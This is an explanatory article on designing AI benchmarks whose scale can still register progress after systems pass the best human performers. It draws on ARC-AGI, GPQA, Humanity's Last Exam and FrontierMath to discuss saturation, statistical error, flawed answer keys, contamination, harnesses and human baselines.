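# Designing AI evaluations with headroom above the best human performers

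## What headroom is and how a test runs out of it

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for grading the answers. Researchers run different systems on it to compare their scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a community shares the benchmark and that the model with the top score counts as the state of the art. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that companies also quote the scores in press releases and regulatory filings.

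A test has headroom above human level if its scores can still rise, and still separate stronger systems from weaker ones, after a system has matched the best people. Designers have usually built tests from tasks that experts could do and machines could not, so a strong human score was at or near the top of the scale. Such tests stop measuring progress once AI systems perform as well as those experts.

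### A test of forty questions

Suppose a test has 40 questions, each scored right or wrong, and the best system so far answers 30 correctly. Headroom is the part of the scale above that best score, here ten questions. The ceiling is the highest score the test can register, which is 40 in principle but may be lower in practice. If several systems reach 38 or 39, the test has reached saturation, meaning the best systems score too close to the ceiling for the test to distinguish them. The opposite problem is a floor effect, where the questions are so hard that nearly every system scores zero. Such a test has plenty of headroom but can't rank most of the systems.

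The ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests has included both a test that became too easy to separate leading models and one that started out too hard. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) asks the test-taker to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner of its first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of a private set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five systems at either 97.5% or 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the series, puts the test-taker in small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. When it launched in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too low to rank them.

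Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a test saturated only when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the apparent ceiling. When the top systems cluster further below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may break. They do not count a human-level score as saturation, because two systems can both reach that level and still differ measurably. A test has headroom above the best people only if it can measure such differences.

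Esposito and Zhang model an item's power to discriminate between leading systems as φ(θ − c)(1 − z). Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading systems, z runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how far the item has leaked into training or become predictable, and φ is a curve that peaks at zero. An item is therefore most useful when its difficulty matches those systems' capability, and less useful when it is easier or harder. They assumed the shape of the curve and did not measure it. The formula shows why a designer might include questions that no current system can answer, since those questions will discriminate between systems later.

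Chance variation in scores limits how small a difference a test can detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, so a score only estimates how the system would do on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error of that estimate (its typical distance from the true value) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. For 36 right out of 40, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or 4.7 percentage points.

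| Score | Share correct | Standard error | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 | 90.0% | 4.7 points | 80.7% to 99.3% | 77.0% to 96.0% |
| 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 92.7% to 102.3% | 87.1% to 99.6% |

The simple intervals overlap from 92.7% to 99.3%, but overlap is only a rough guide. An interval around the difference is the direct check. The difference is 7.5 points with a standard error of about 5.3, so the true gap could be anywhere from −3 to +18 points. That range includes zero, so the two systems may be equally good.

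The simple interval for a score of 39 extends to 102.3%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the simple formula on small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval (1927), which stays between 0 and 100%. The last column of the table uses Wilson intervals, and they still overlap.

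When both systems took the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question, which removes some of the noise. If the stronger system got everything the weaker one got and three more, only those three questions are evidence that it is better. If the systems were equally good, three such questions would all favor the same system a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all agree a quarter of the time. It takes six questions for that probability to drop below the customary one in twenty. This test therefore runs out of usable headroom once the record passes 34 out of 40, because a successor could then gain at most five questions, and even a perfect score could not establish by that standard that it was better.

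A longer test helps. By the simple formula, 80 questions are just enough to separate scores of 90% and 97.5%. Asking each question several times also helps, but in Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

So far we have assumed that every official answer is right. An answer-key error is an item whose official answer or wording is wrong, so that a correct solver loses the mark. If a share e of the items has such an error, a solver who makes no mistakes scores about 1 − e. This is approximate because a good solver sometimes gets the mark on an ambiguous item by luck. With two errors among 40 items, e is 5% and the perfect solver gets 38. Errors also narrow the gaps between scores. A solver whose true accuracy is a scores roughly a(1 − e), so true accuracies of 90% and 100% come out as 85.5% and 95%. A system that scores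 39 on this test has given at least one wrong answer that matches the key, either by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by having memorised the key.

### Memory, software and money

The usual worry about a high score is that the model memorised the answers. A test is contaminated when its questions or solutions appear in the model's training data, and a contaminated score measures recall as well as skill. Evidence of contamination tends to be indirect. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzle files use, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the numbering.

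OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, which left no headroom. OpenAI then built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, which restored 61 points of headroom, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so these drops don't reliably measure contamination.

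A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its attempts and may call it many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scaffolding" and gives an external calculator as an example. The harness had a very large effect on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% at that setting, and 99.9% two settings lower, in the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

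A harness tailored to particular tasks can produce an even wider gap. Before the launch, on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% in a harness built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as a reason to keep such harnesses off its official leaderboard, since scores obtained with them partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote them.

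The budget is the money, computation or time that a system may spend on one attempt. To limit computing costs, the Foundation ends a system's attempt at a level once the system has used five times as many actions as the median person. Spending more does not always produce a better score. Among Astra's runs in the standard harness, the highest-scoring run was also the cheapest, at about $26,000. The human testers on ARC-AGI-3 also had a budget, with a hard limit of 30 minutes per game, and were paid roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

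### Whose level is the human level?

A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Many benchmarks have no baseline, and those that do often leave the conditions unstated. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found human baselines in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, calls for designers to say whether their human score came from average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use.

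"Human level" can mean at least three things: the level of an average person, of an expert in the field, or of the best performer or team. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against a well-educated adult. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the "Levels of AGI" scale of Morris and colleagues as comparing AI with skilled adults, with levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and a final level for systems that outperform everyone.

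Suppose that on the 40-question test an average person scores 8, a typical specialist 24, the best specialist 33, and a team of specialists pooling their answers 38. A system that scores 30 would be far above human level if compared with the average person, but clearly below it if compared with the team. The choice of comparison also determines the headroom, which is 16 questions above the typical specialist but only two above the team, too few to show that a system is better than the team.

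ARC-AGI-3 is at the ordinary end of this range. Its designers wanted games that people could solve on first sight without training, and they describe it as 100% solvable by humans. They required that at least two people, out of a panel of about ten members of the public, complete each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 plays of the 25 public games, or 42%, ended in a full solution. On one game, only 2 of 14 players completed it. The 100% figure therefore describes the panel as a whole, and most individual attempts failed.

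The scoring puts the ceiling close to that ordinary level. For each level of a game, the Foundation sets a baseline, *h*, at the median number of actions among only the people who completed that level. A system that needs *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², so taking 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1%. Efficiency beyond 1.15 times the baseline earns nothing extra, and no game can score above 100%. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its maximum setting in the second harness, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of that advantage could not appear in its score, and a successor that needed half as many actions as Astra would also score about 100%.

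After reading the paper, the forum writer momom2 objected that the rules prevent anyone from measuring superhuman performance and make the test almost a yes-or-no question of whether a system matches the best human. The first objection is correct, but the second goes too far, partly because the baseline is a median and partly because Astra's scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across its reasoning settings, so the scale did register intermediate performance. The cap is reasonable because the Foundation set out to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, which leaves little of that gap to measure.

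The opposite design is to set tasks that no person has done. FrontierMath: Open Problems, from the research organisation Epoch AI, collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The human score on every item is zero, whether the baseline is an average adult or the entire profession, so the three meanings of human level coincide and a single solution exceeds them all. A solution is stronger evidence of ability if people had tried hard to find one, since some problems stay open only because few have looked at them. Such a test also risks a floor effect, in which systems of very different ability all score zero and their scores don't reflect the difference.

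### Burnham's recipe

In May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI wrote in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* that classic reasoning tests had four features. The tasks were text-only, an expert could finish them in several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and human experts did better than AI systems. Burnham considers this combination obsolete and advises test designers to give up at least one of the four.

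Giving up text-only tasks means adding images and spatial reasoning. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked AI systems to find the step in the manual where each part is first used. The top models scored around 40%. Giving up short tasks could mean having a player learn over a long series of card games, or asking for a C compiler (the program that turns C code into something a machine can run) as good as the ones in common use. Human judges can mark answers that are hard to grade, as at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges applied the same criteria to AI solutions as to those of human contestants. The last option is to aim well above expert ability, with open problems or with optimisation tasks where scores can keep improving past the human baseline.

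Burnham called all four directions "far from saturated" and tentatively placed ARC-AGI among the visual tests. Four months later Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3. Only the last direction puts the ceiling above human performance by definition. Pictures make a test harder for present systems, but a careful person gets close to a perfect score on the furniture task in half an hour. Long tasks and judged work may or may not leave room above human performance. A compiler can be faster than any that people have written, and a jury can prefer an AI system's story to every human entry, provided that the scale has room to record it.

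### Grading what nobody can do yet

Someone has to know the answers to write an answer key. When a test goes beyond human ability, designers have to grade it another way, and they have four main options.

A verifier is a computer program that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. It suits problems with a generator-verifier gap, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. Many open questions have no short solution that can be checked this way, because answering them requires an argument.

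Formal proof extends mechanical checking to arguments. The solver writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. People don't have to judge the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

Referees can judge work that fits neither kind of check, as the Olympiad judges did. This assumes that people can recognise work better than they could produce themselves. Judging each answer takes expert time, and two referees may disagree.

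The remaining way is to score results on a scale with no upper limit instead of against a correct answer. AlgoTune, one of Burnham's examples, measures how much an AI system can speed up general-purpose numerical programs. Designers of such tasks often include a reference solution, a strong human-made one that marks a point on the scale, which a system can surpass. A program might run twice as fast as the best human version, even if nobody knows how much faster it could become.

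## Expert-written exams: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

One way to build a test near the top of human ability is to ask specialists for the hardest questions they can answer. Specialists wrote both GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which covers biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers more than a hundred subjects. Each question is therefore one that somebody can answer, or at least believes they can. To find out whether the questions were hard enough, GPQA tested them on people and HLE tested them on AI models, and this difference had a large effect on the quality of the answer keys.

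### GPQA's control group

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and six colleagues, from New York University and the AI company Anthropic, presented GPQA at a conference in 2024. Specialists wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field also tried, with unrestricted use of the web, to test whether the questions were "Google-proof", meaning that they could not find the answers by searching. According to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, the experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that were clear in hindsight. The outsiders scored 34%, nine points better than random guessing.

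*GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, includes a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker has to pick the energy difference at which an experimenter could clearly tell the states apart. This requires knowing that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and that the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

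Evaluators generally use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three outsiders got right. Testing outsiders removes easy questions. If each outsider had a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, it would have about a 3% chance of meeting the outsider criterion, compared with 84% for a question on which all three could only guess. Testing experts protects against errors in the answer key, because an expert who works out the right answer will not match a wrong key, and the question will be dropped.

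LabIndex reports that the experts scored 81.3% on Diamond. That figure probably overstates their accuracy, since the designers chose these questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

### Seventy thousand attempts to stump a model

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, asked specialists around the world to submit questions for HLE (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE contributors, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

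The public version of Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. An AI model compares each response with the official answer, allowing for differences in format, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

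Before a contributor could submit a question, the platform tested it on four leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), plus two more if it had no images. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors refine them, and organisers and experts approved the final set. The organisers kept further questions private to check later whether models had overfitted to the public ones.

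### What the filter did to the questions

The rule guarantees a low starting score, and the designers acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank could score nearly 5%. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, which is no better than a guesser might do. All three were used in the filtering, which removed most of the questions they could answer. They scored above zero partly because models answer inconsistently. A model that gets a question right one time in three has a two-in-three chance of missing it during filtering, and may then get it right in the evaluation. The designers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

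The same rule also concentrates errors in the questions that remain. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models between them solve 80% of the 950 sound questions but never give the official answer to any of the 50 faulty ones. The filter then removes 760 sound questions and no faulty ones. Of the 240 that remain, 50 are faulty, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

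If e is the share of faulty questions at the start and a is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then the share of faulty questions after removing those the models answer correctly is e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − a)). This share grows as the models improve. If they could solve 95% of the sound questions, just over half of the remaining questions would be faulty. The real effect is somewhat weaker, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author and matches the wrong key.

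An ambiguous question can also count as too hard for the models if it has two defensible readings and they take the one its author did not intend. Contributors could edit a question after a model had answered it. The guidelines encouraged them to do so, for instance by changing the number of options, when the model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Prizes and authorship gave contributors a reason to keep editing until the models failed, and making a question less clear can cause that failure.

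Expert review could have caught these faults, but the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. According to the original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes to check.

The filter is also a poor measure of how hard a question is for people. A University of Sydney (2026) commentary describes the collection as designed to probe what today's AI systems cannot do, which differs from what people find difficult. An anatomist with the right monograph open might answer the hummingbird question in a minute. GPQA's outsiders, who had web access, could have exposed a question like that. HLE's organisers did give questions to models with search tools, and they removed those whose answers were easy to find online. But many specialist sources are hard to find online,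 so a question can pass that check even if answering it only takes looking it up in the right book.

### The audits

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed mistakes in HLE when it tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions. Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, then had the agent and a team of experts compare the official answers with published research. The comparison covered 321 text-only questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers (±3.7 points) and supported about half. The verdict on roughly a fifth depended on interpretation. Skarlinski and colleagues blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted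 questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

A contradiction in the literature doesn't always settle whether an answer is wrong. In the forum discussion of *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, one reader argued that no snakefly had been found in New Zealand, so there could be no record of them feeding on certain species there. Another replied that, according to an encyclopedia of insects, people had introduced snakeflies to the country around 1900, although the snakeflies did not become established.

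The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI answered with audits of their own. Before release, they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. They used the results to remove or revise similar faulty questions, then audited another 200. Organisers, authors and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. They estimated a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement for the whole public set. Prompted by FutureHouse's criticism, they also audited a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. That rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as faulty.

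They gave several reasons why outsiders might reject a sound question. A second reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some questions drew on contributors' own experiments, which literature searches often cannot confirm. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible of the listed options, but critics had looked for proof that the answer was true in general.

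The argument for using several reviewers is persuasive, because discussion cleared more than a quarter of the questions that a single dissenter would have rejected. The point about unpublished experiments is a weaker defence, because the designers promised answers that were "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If another specialist can't check an answer, the question fails that standard even when its author is right. An error rate of 18% is still high for an exam meant to distinguish the strongest systems.

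The largest outside revision came from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops AI models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several AI models made eight attempts at each question, and in-house reviewers weighed the evidence. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 after two independent teams of experts had proposed corrections, and left 689 as uncertain.

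Fewer than three-quarters of the official answers were wrong, because many of the repaired questions had faults only in the worked solution, which does not affect the score. The uncertain group also includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle. Zhai and colleagues measured scores on text-only questions before and after the repairs, which gives a better estimate.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired version | Questions with a changed wording or answer, original | The same questions, repaired |
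|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for the other two models in the table. So Zhai and colleagues altered the wording or official answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, although some of those changes only corrected notation.

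One of their repairs shows how a wrong answer key could get past the filter. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. One question was about the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 1, because different routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the exam.

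The wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were. HLE requires models to state their confidence in each answer and measures calibration error, the typical gap between that confidence and actual accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the repairs.

Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help check and repair the questions, which could have biased the new answers towards what models tend to say. But experts made the final decisions, and on the repaired questions, two of the three models in the table scored within four points of their overall result, which suggests that the repairs did not make those questions unusually easy. The corrections raised the scores of all seven reported models without changing their order.

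After launching Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also offered rewards for reports of errors, and corrected the main ones they confirmed. They have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending, for use when models approach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table below shows how some leading models scored on both exams. Vals AI measured the GPQA scores. The HLE scores up to GPT-5 come from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Gemini 3 Pro's from Zhai and colleagues, and Claude Fable 5's from Artificial Analysis. The last two HLE scores cover only text questions, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

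| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | HLE without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 59.3% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 2024 | 73.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 80.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 93.2% | 55.5% |

GPQA had some headroom above human level because individual experts make mistakes that the answer key doesn't share. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 84.1%, passing the experts' 81.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, reached 95.5%, or 189 of the 198 questions. It still led Vals AI's table on 1 September 2026, but Vals AI had by then declared the exam saturated and stopped running it on new models. By the simple error formula, Gemini's score cannot be reliably distinguished from those of the next 23 models, which go down to 90.9%.

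Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% as the highest GPQA score. If 8% of the questions were invalid, a perfect solver would score about 92%, or 94% with lucky guesses on the invalid questions. Either fewer questions are invalid than Epoch AI estimated, or the models are matching some of the faulty answer keys.

HLE has lasted longer than GPQA. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the GPQA score rose by 1.5 points and the HLE score by about 15. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' combined index included both exams. The version used in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* includes HLE but not GPQA. Still, HLE scores have climbed quickly. Phan and colleagues forecast in January 2025 that models could pass 50% by the end of that year, which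 was only slightly too early for models without tools.

Models score higher with tools such as web search. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results announced by developers, including 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 64.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Claude Fable 5 also scored 64.5% with tools, nine points above its result in the table. Search helps because the exam contains so many obscure facts, but it may also lead a model to the published questions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because the official leaderboard excludes tools, which has left people confused about the record.

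When Epoch AI ran GPQA on models released between 2023 and 2025, its results were close to most of the developers' own figures, so the scores developers announce are not necessarily inflated. For HLE with tools, differences between the tools probably make scores harder to compare than any inflation does.

HLE's remaining headroom depends on which error estimate is right. If 15.4% of the questions are faulty, the ceiling is near 85%, and if 26% are faulty, it is near 74%. The best score with tools is therefore perhaps 10 to 20 points below the ceiling, though it is 35 points below 100%.

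### Above which humans?

On GPQA, "above human" has a fairly clear meaning because specialists answered questions that other people had written in their field. The leading models now make fewer mistakes than those specialists did. Humanity's Last Exam reports no such human baseline, and the exam's breadth makes one hard to define.

The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, so an average subject has fewer than 25. A specialist who took the whole exam and answered every question in one such subject correctly would score less than 1% from those questions, and guessing on the multiple-choice questions elsewhere would bring the total to less than 6%. A mathematician could do better because mathematics makes up so much of the exam, but its questions come from many different branches. By this comparison o1, which scored 8.0% at launch, may already have been above most individual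 specialists when the designers were describing a marked gap between AI and experts.

The gap that "Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) refers to is between AI systems and experts as a group, with each expert answering questions in their own subject. If the contributors each answered the questions they had written, they would together score 100%, because their answers are the answer key. No system can score higher, so HLE has no headroom above its contributors as a group.

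HLE could have headroom above a specialist who works in the right field but did not write the question, which is the comparison GPQA makes. The students who audited HLE came close to providing that baseline, but the published figure is the rate of disagreement after discussion, not how many questions they solved unaided. That baseline would also need careful interpretation, because a specialist may fail a question only because it depends on the unpublished result of someone else's experiment.

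A system that scores 55% on HLE has a breadth of knowledge that no person has. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a system could do independent research.

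## Research mathematics with known answers: FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 4

Many of the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam depended on which papers a reviewer had read. Mathematics ought to be easier to mark, because anyone who reasons correctly should reach the same answer. Epoch AI relied on this when it launched FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians, including professors and Fields medallists, helped develop the problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

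Each FrontierMath problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it could not be in any model's training data. Its answer had to be something a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. A solver also had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and shortcuts. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve one.

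Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added in July 2025, has research-level problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent some weeks on a short project in their own field and condensed the result into one checkable question, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published only twelve of them, ten from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4, and normally reports scores on the rest.

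For each problem, a model can reason at length and run short Python programs before submitting a small program that outputs its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and there is no partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem and requires the model to submit its answer once it has used 660,000.

### An answer with twenty-five digits

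In one of the public sample problems, the solver must find a polynomial p of degree 19 for which p(x) − p(y) splits into at least three factors, not all of them linear. One factor is always x − y, because the expression is zero whenever x and y are equal. The polynomial must also have real coefficients, contain only odd powers of x, begin with x¹⁹ and end with −19x. The solver submits the value of p(19).

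The polynomial that works satisfies p(u + 1/u) = u¹⁹ + 1/u¹⁹. Substituting x = u + 1/u and y = v + 1/v shows how p(x) − p(y) factors. We have p(x) = p(y) exactly when v equals u or 1/u multiplied by a complex 19th root of 1. The root 1 gives the factor x − y. The other 18 roots form nine pairs, each giving a quadratic factor, so there are ten factors in all. A theorem about permutation groups rules out every other candidate except variants of x¹⁹, for which all the factors are linear. The −19x term then fixes the scale.

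To find p(19), choose u so that u + 1/u = 19, and let sₙ stand for uⁿ + 1/uⁿ. The sequence starts with s₀ = 2 and s₁ = 19, and each later term is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that. This gives s₂ = 359 and s₃ = 6,802, and continuing to s₁₉ gives p(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody will guess that number by chance, and a near miss earns nothing. A solver who overlooked the condition about factors and tried x¹⁹ − 19x, for example, would get a number about 5% too large. But the format doesn't check the reasoning. A solver who happened to know this family of polynomials could confirm that one of them fits, compute the value and score the point without proving that nothing else qualifies. This kind of shortcut was used when Tier 4 launched. henry reports that all the models tested had solved three problems between them, with the help of correct assumptions that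 they had not justified.

### Forty people at MIT

Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to obtain a human baseline. About forty subject specialists and outstanding undergraduates competed in eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the average team score as 19%, with most teams between 13% and 26%. The teams' combined score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five of the 23 problems, or 22%, and at least one team also solved each of those five.

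The competition had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the scores for difficulty. The adjusted scores were about 30% for an average team and 52% for the teams combined, and Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50%. It doubted the adjustment, however, because the same method predicted a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full benchmark, and the model had scored 19%.

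The time limit makes even the upper figure a weak guide to the best human performance. Teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is less than twelve minutes of team time per problem, or about 50 minutes of one person's time if the team divided the work. Specialists usually need hours or days. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so participants were also working partly outside their own fields. Epoch AI's later audit of the benchmark raises the possibility that some teams lost marks for correct answers.

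The mathematicians who previewed the problems in 2024 expected them to stay difficult for AI. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging" and thought that, in the near term, anyone without a real expert in the field would need something like a graduate student in a related area, working with AI and algebra software, to solve them. According to henry, Tao also expected the hardest problems to remain beyond AI for several years. Timothy Gowers said the ones he saw "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

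### The scores

In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. A year later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. That score was already within the suggested human range.

Tier 4 scores followed the same course from a lower start. The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5% according to henry, and 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. GPT-5 Pro solved six that autumn (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% in January 2026 (longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem*, 2026), and GPT-5.4 added another seven points in March (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).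 The June and September scores are on a corrected version of the tier with 41 private problems.

| System | Date | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 31% | 15 of 48 |
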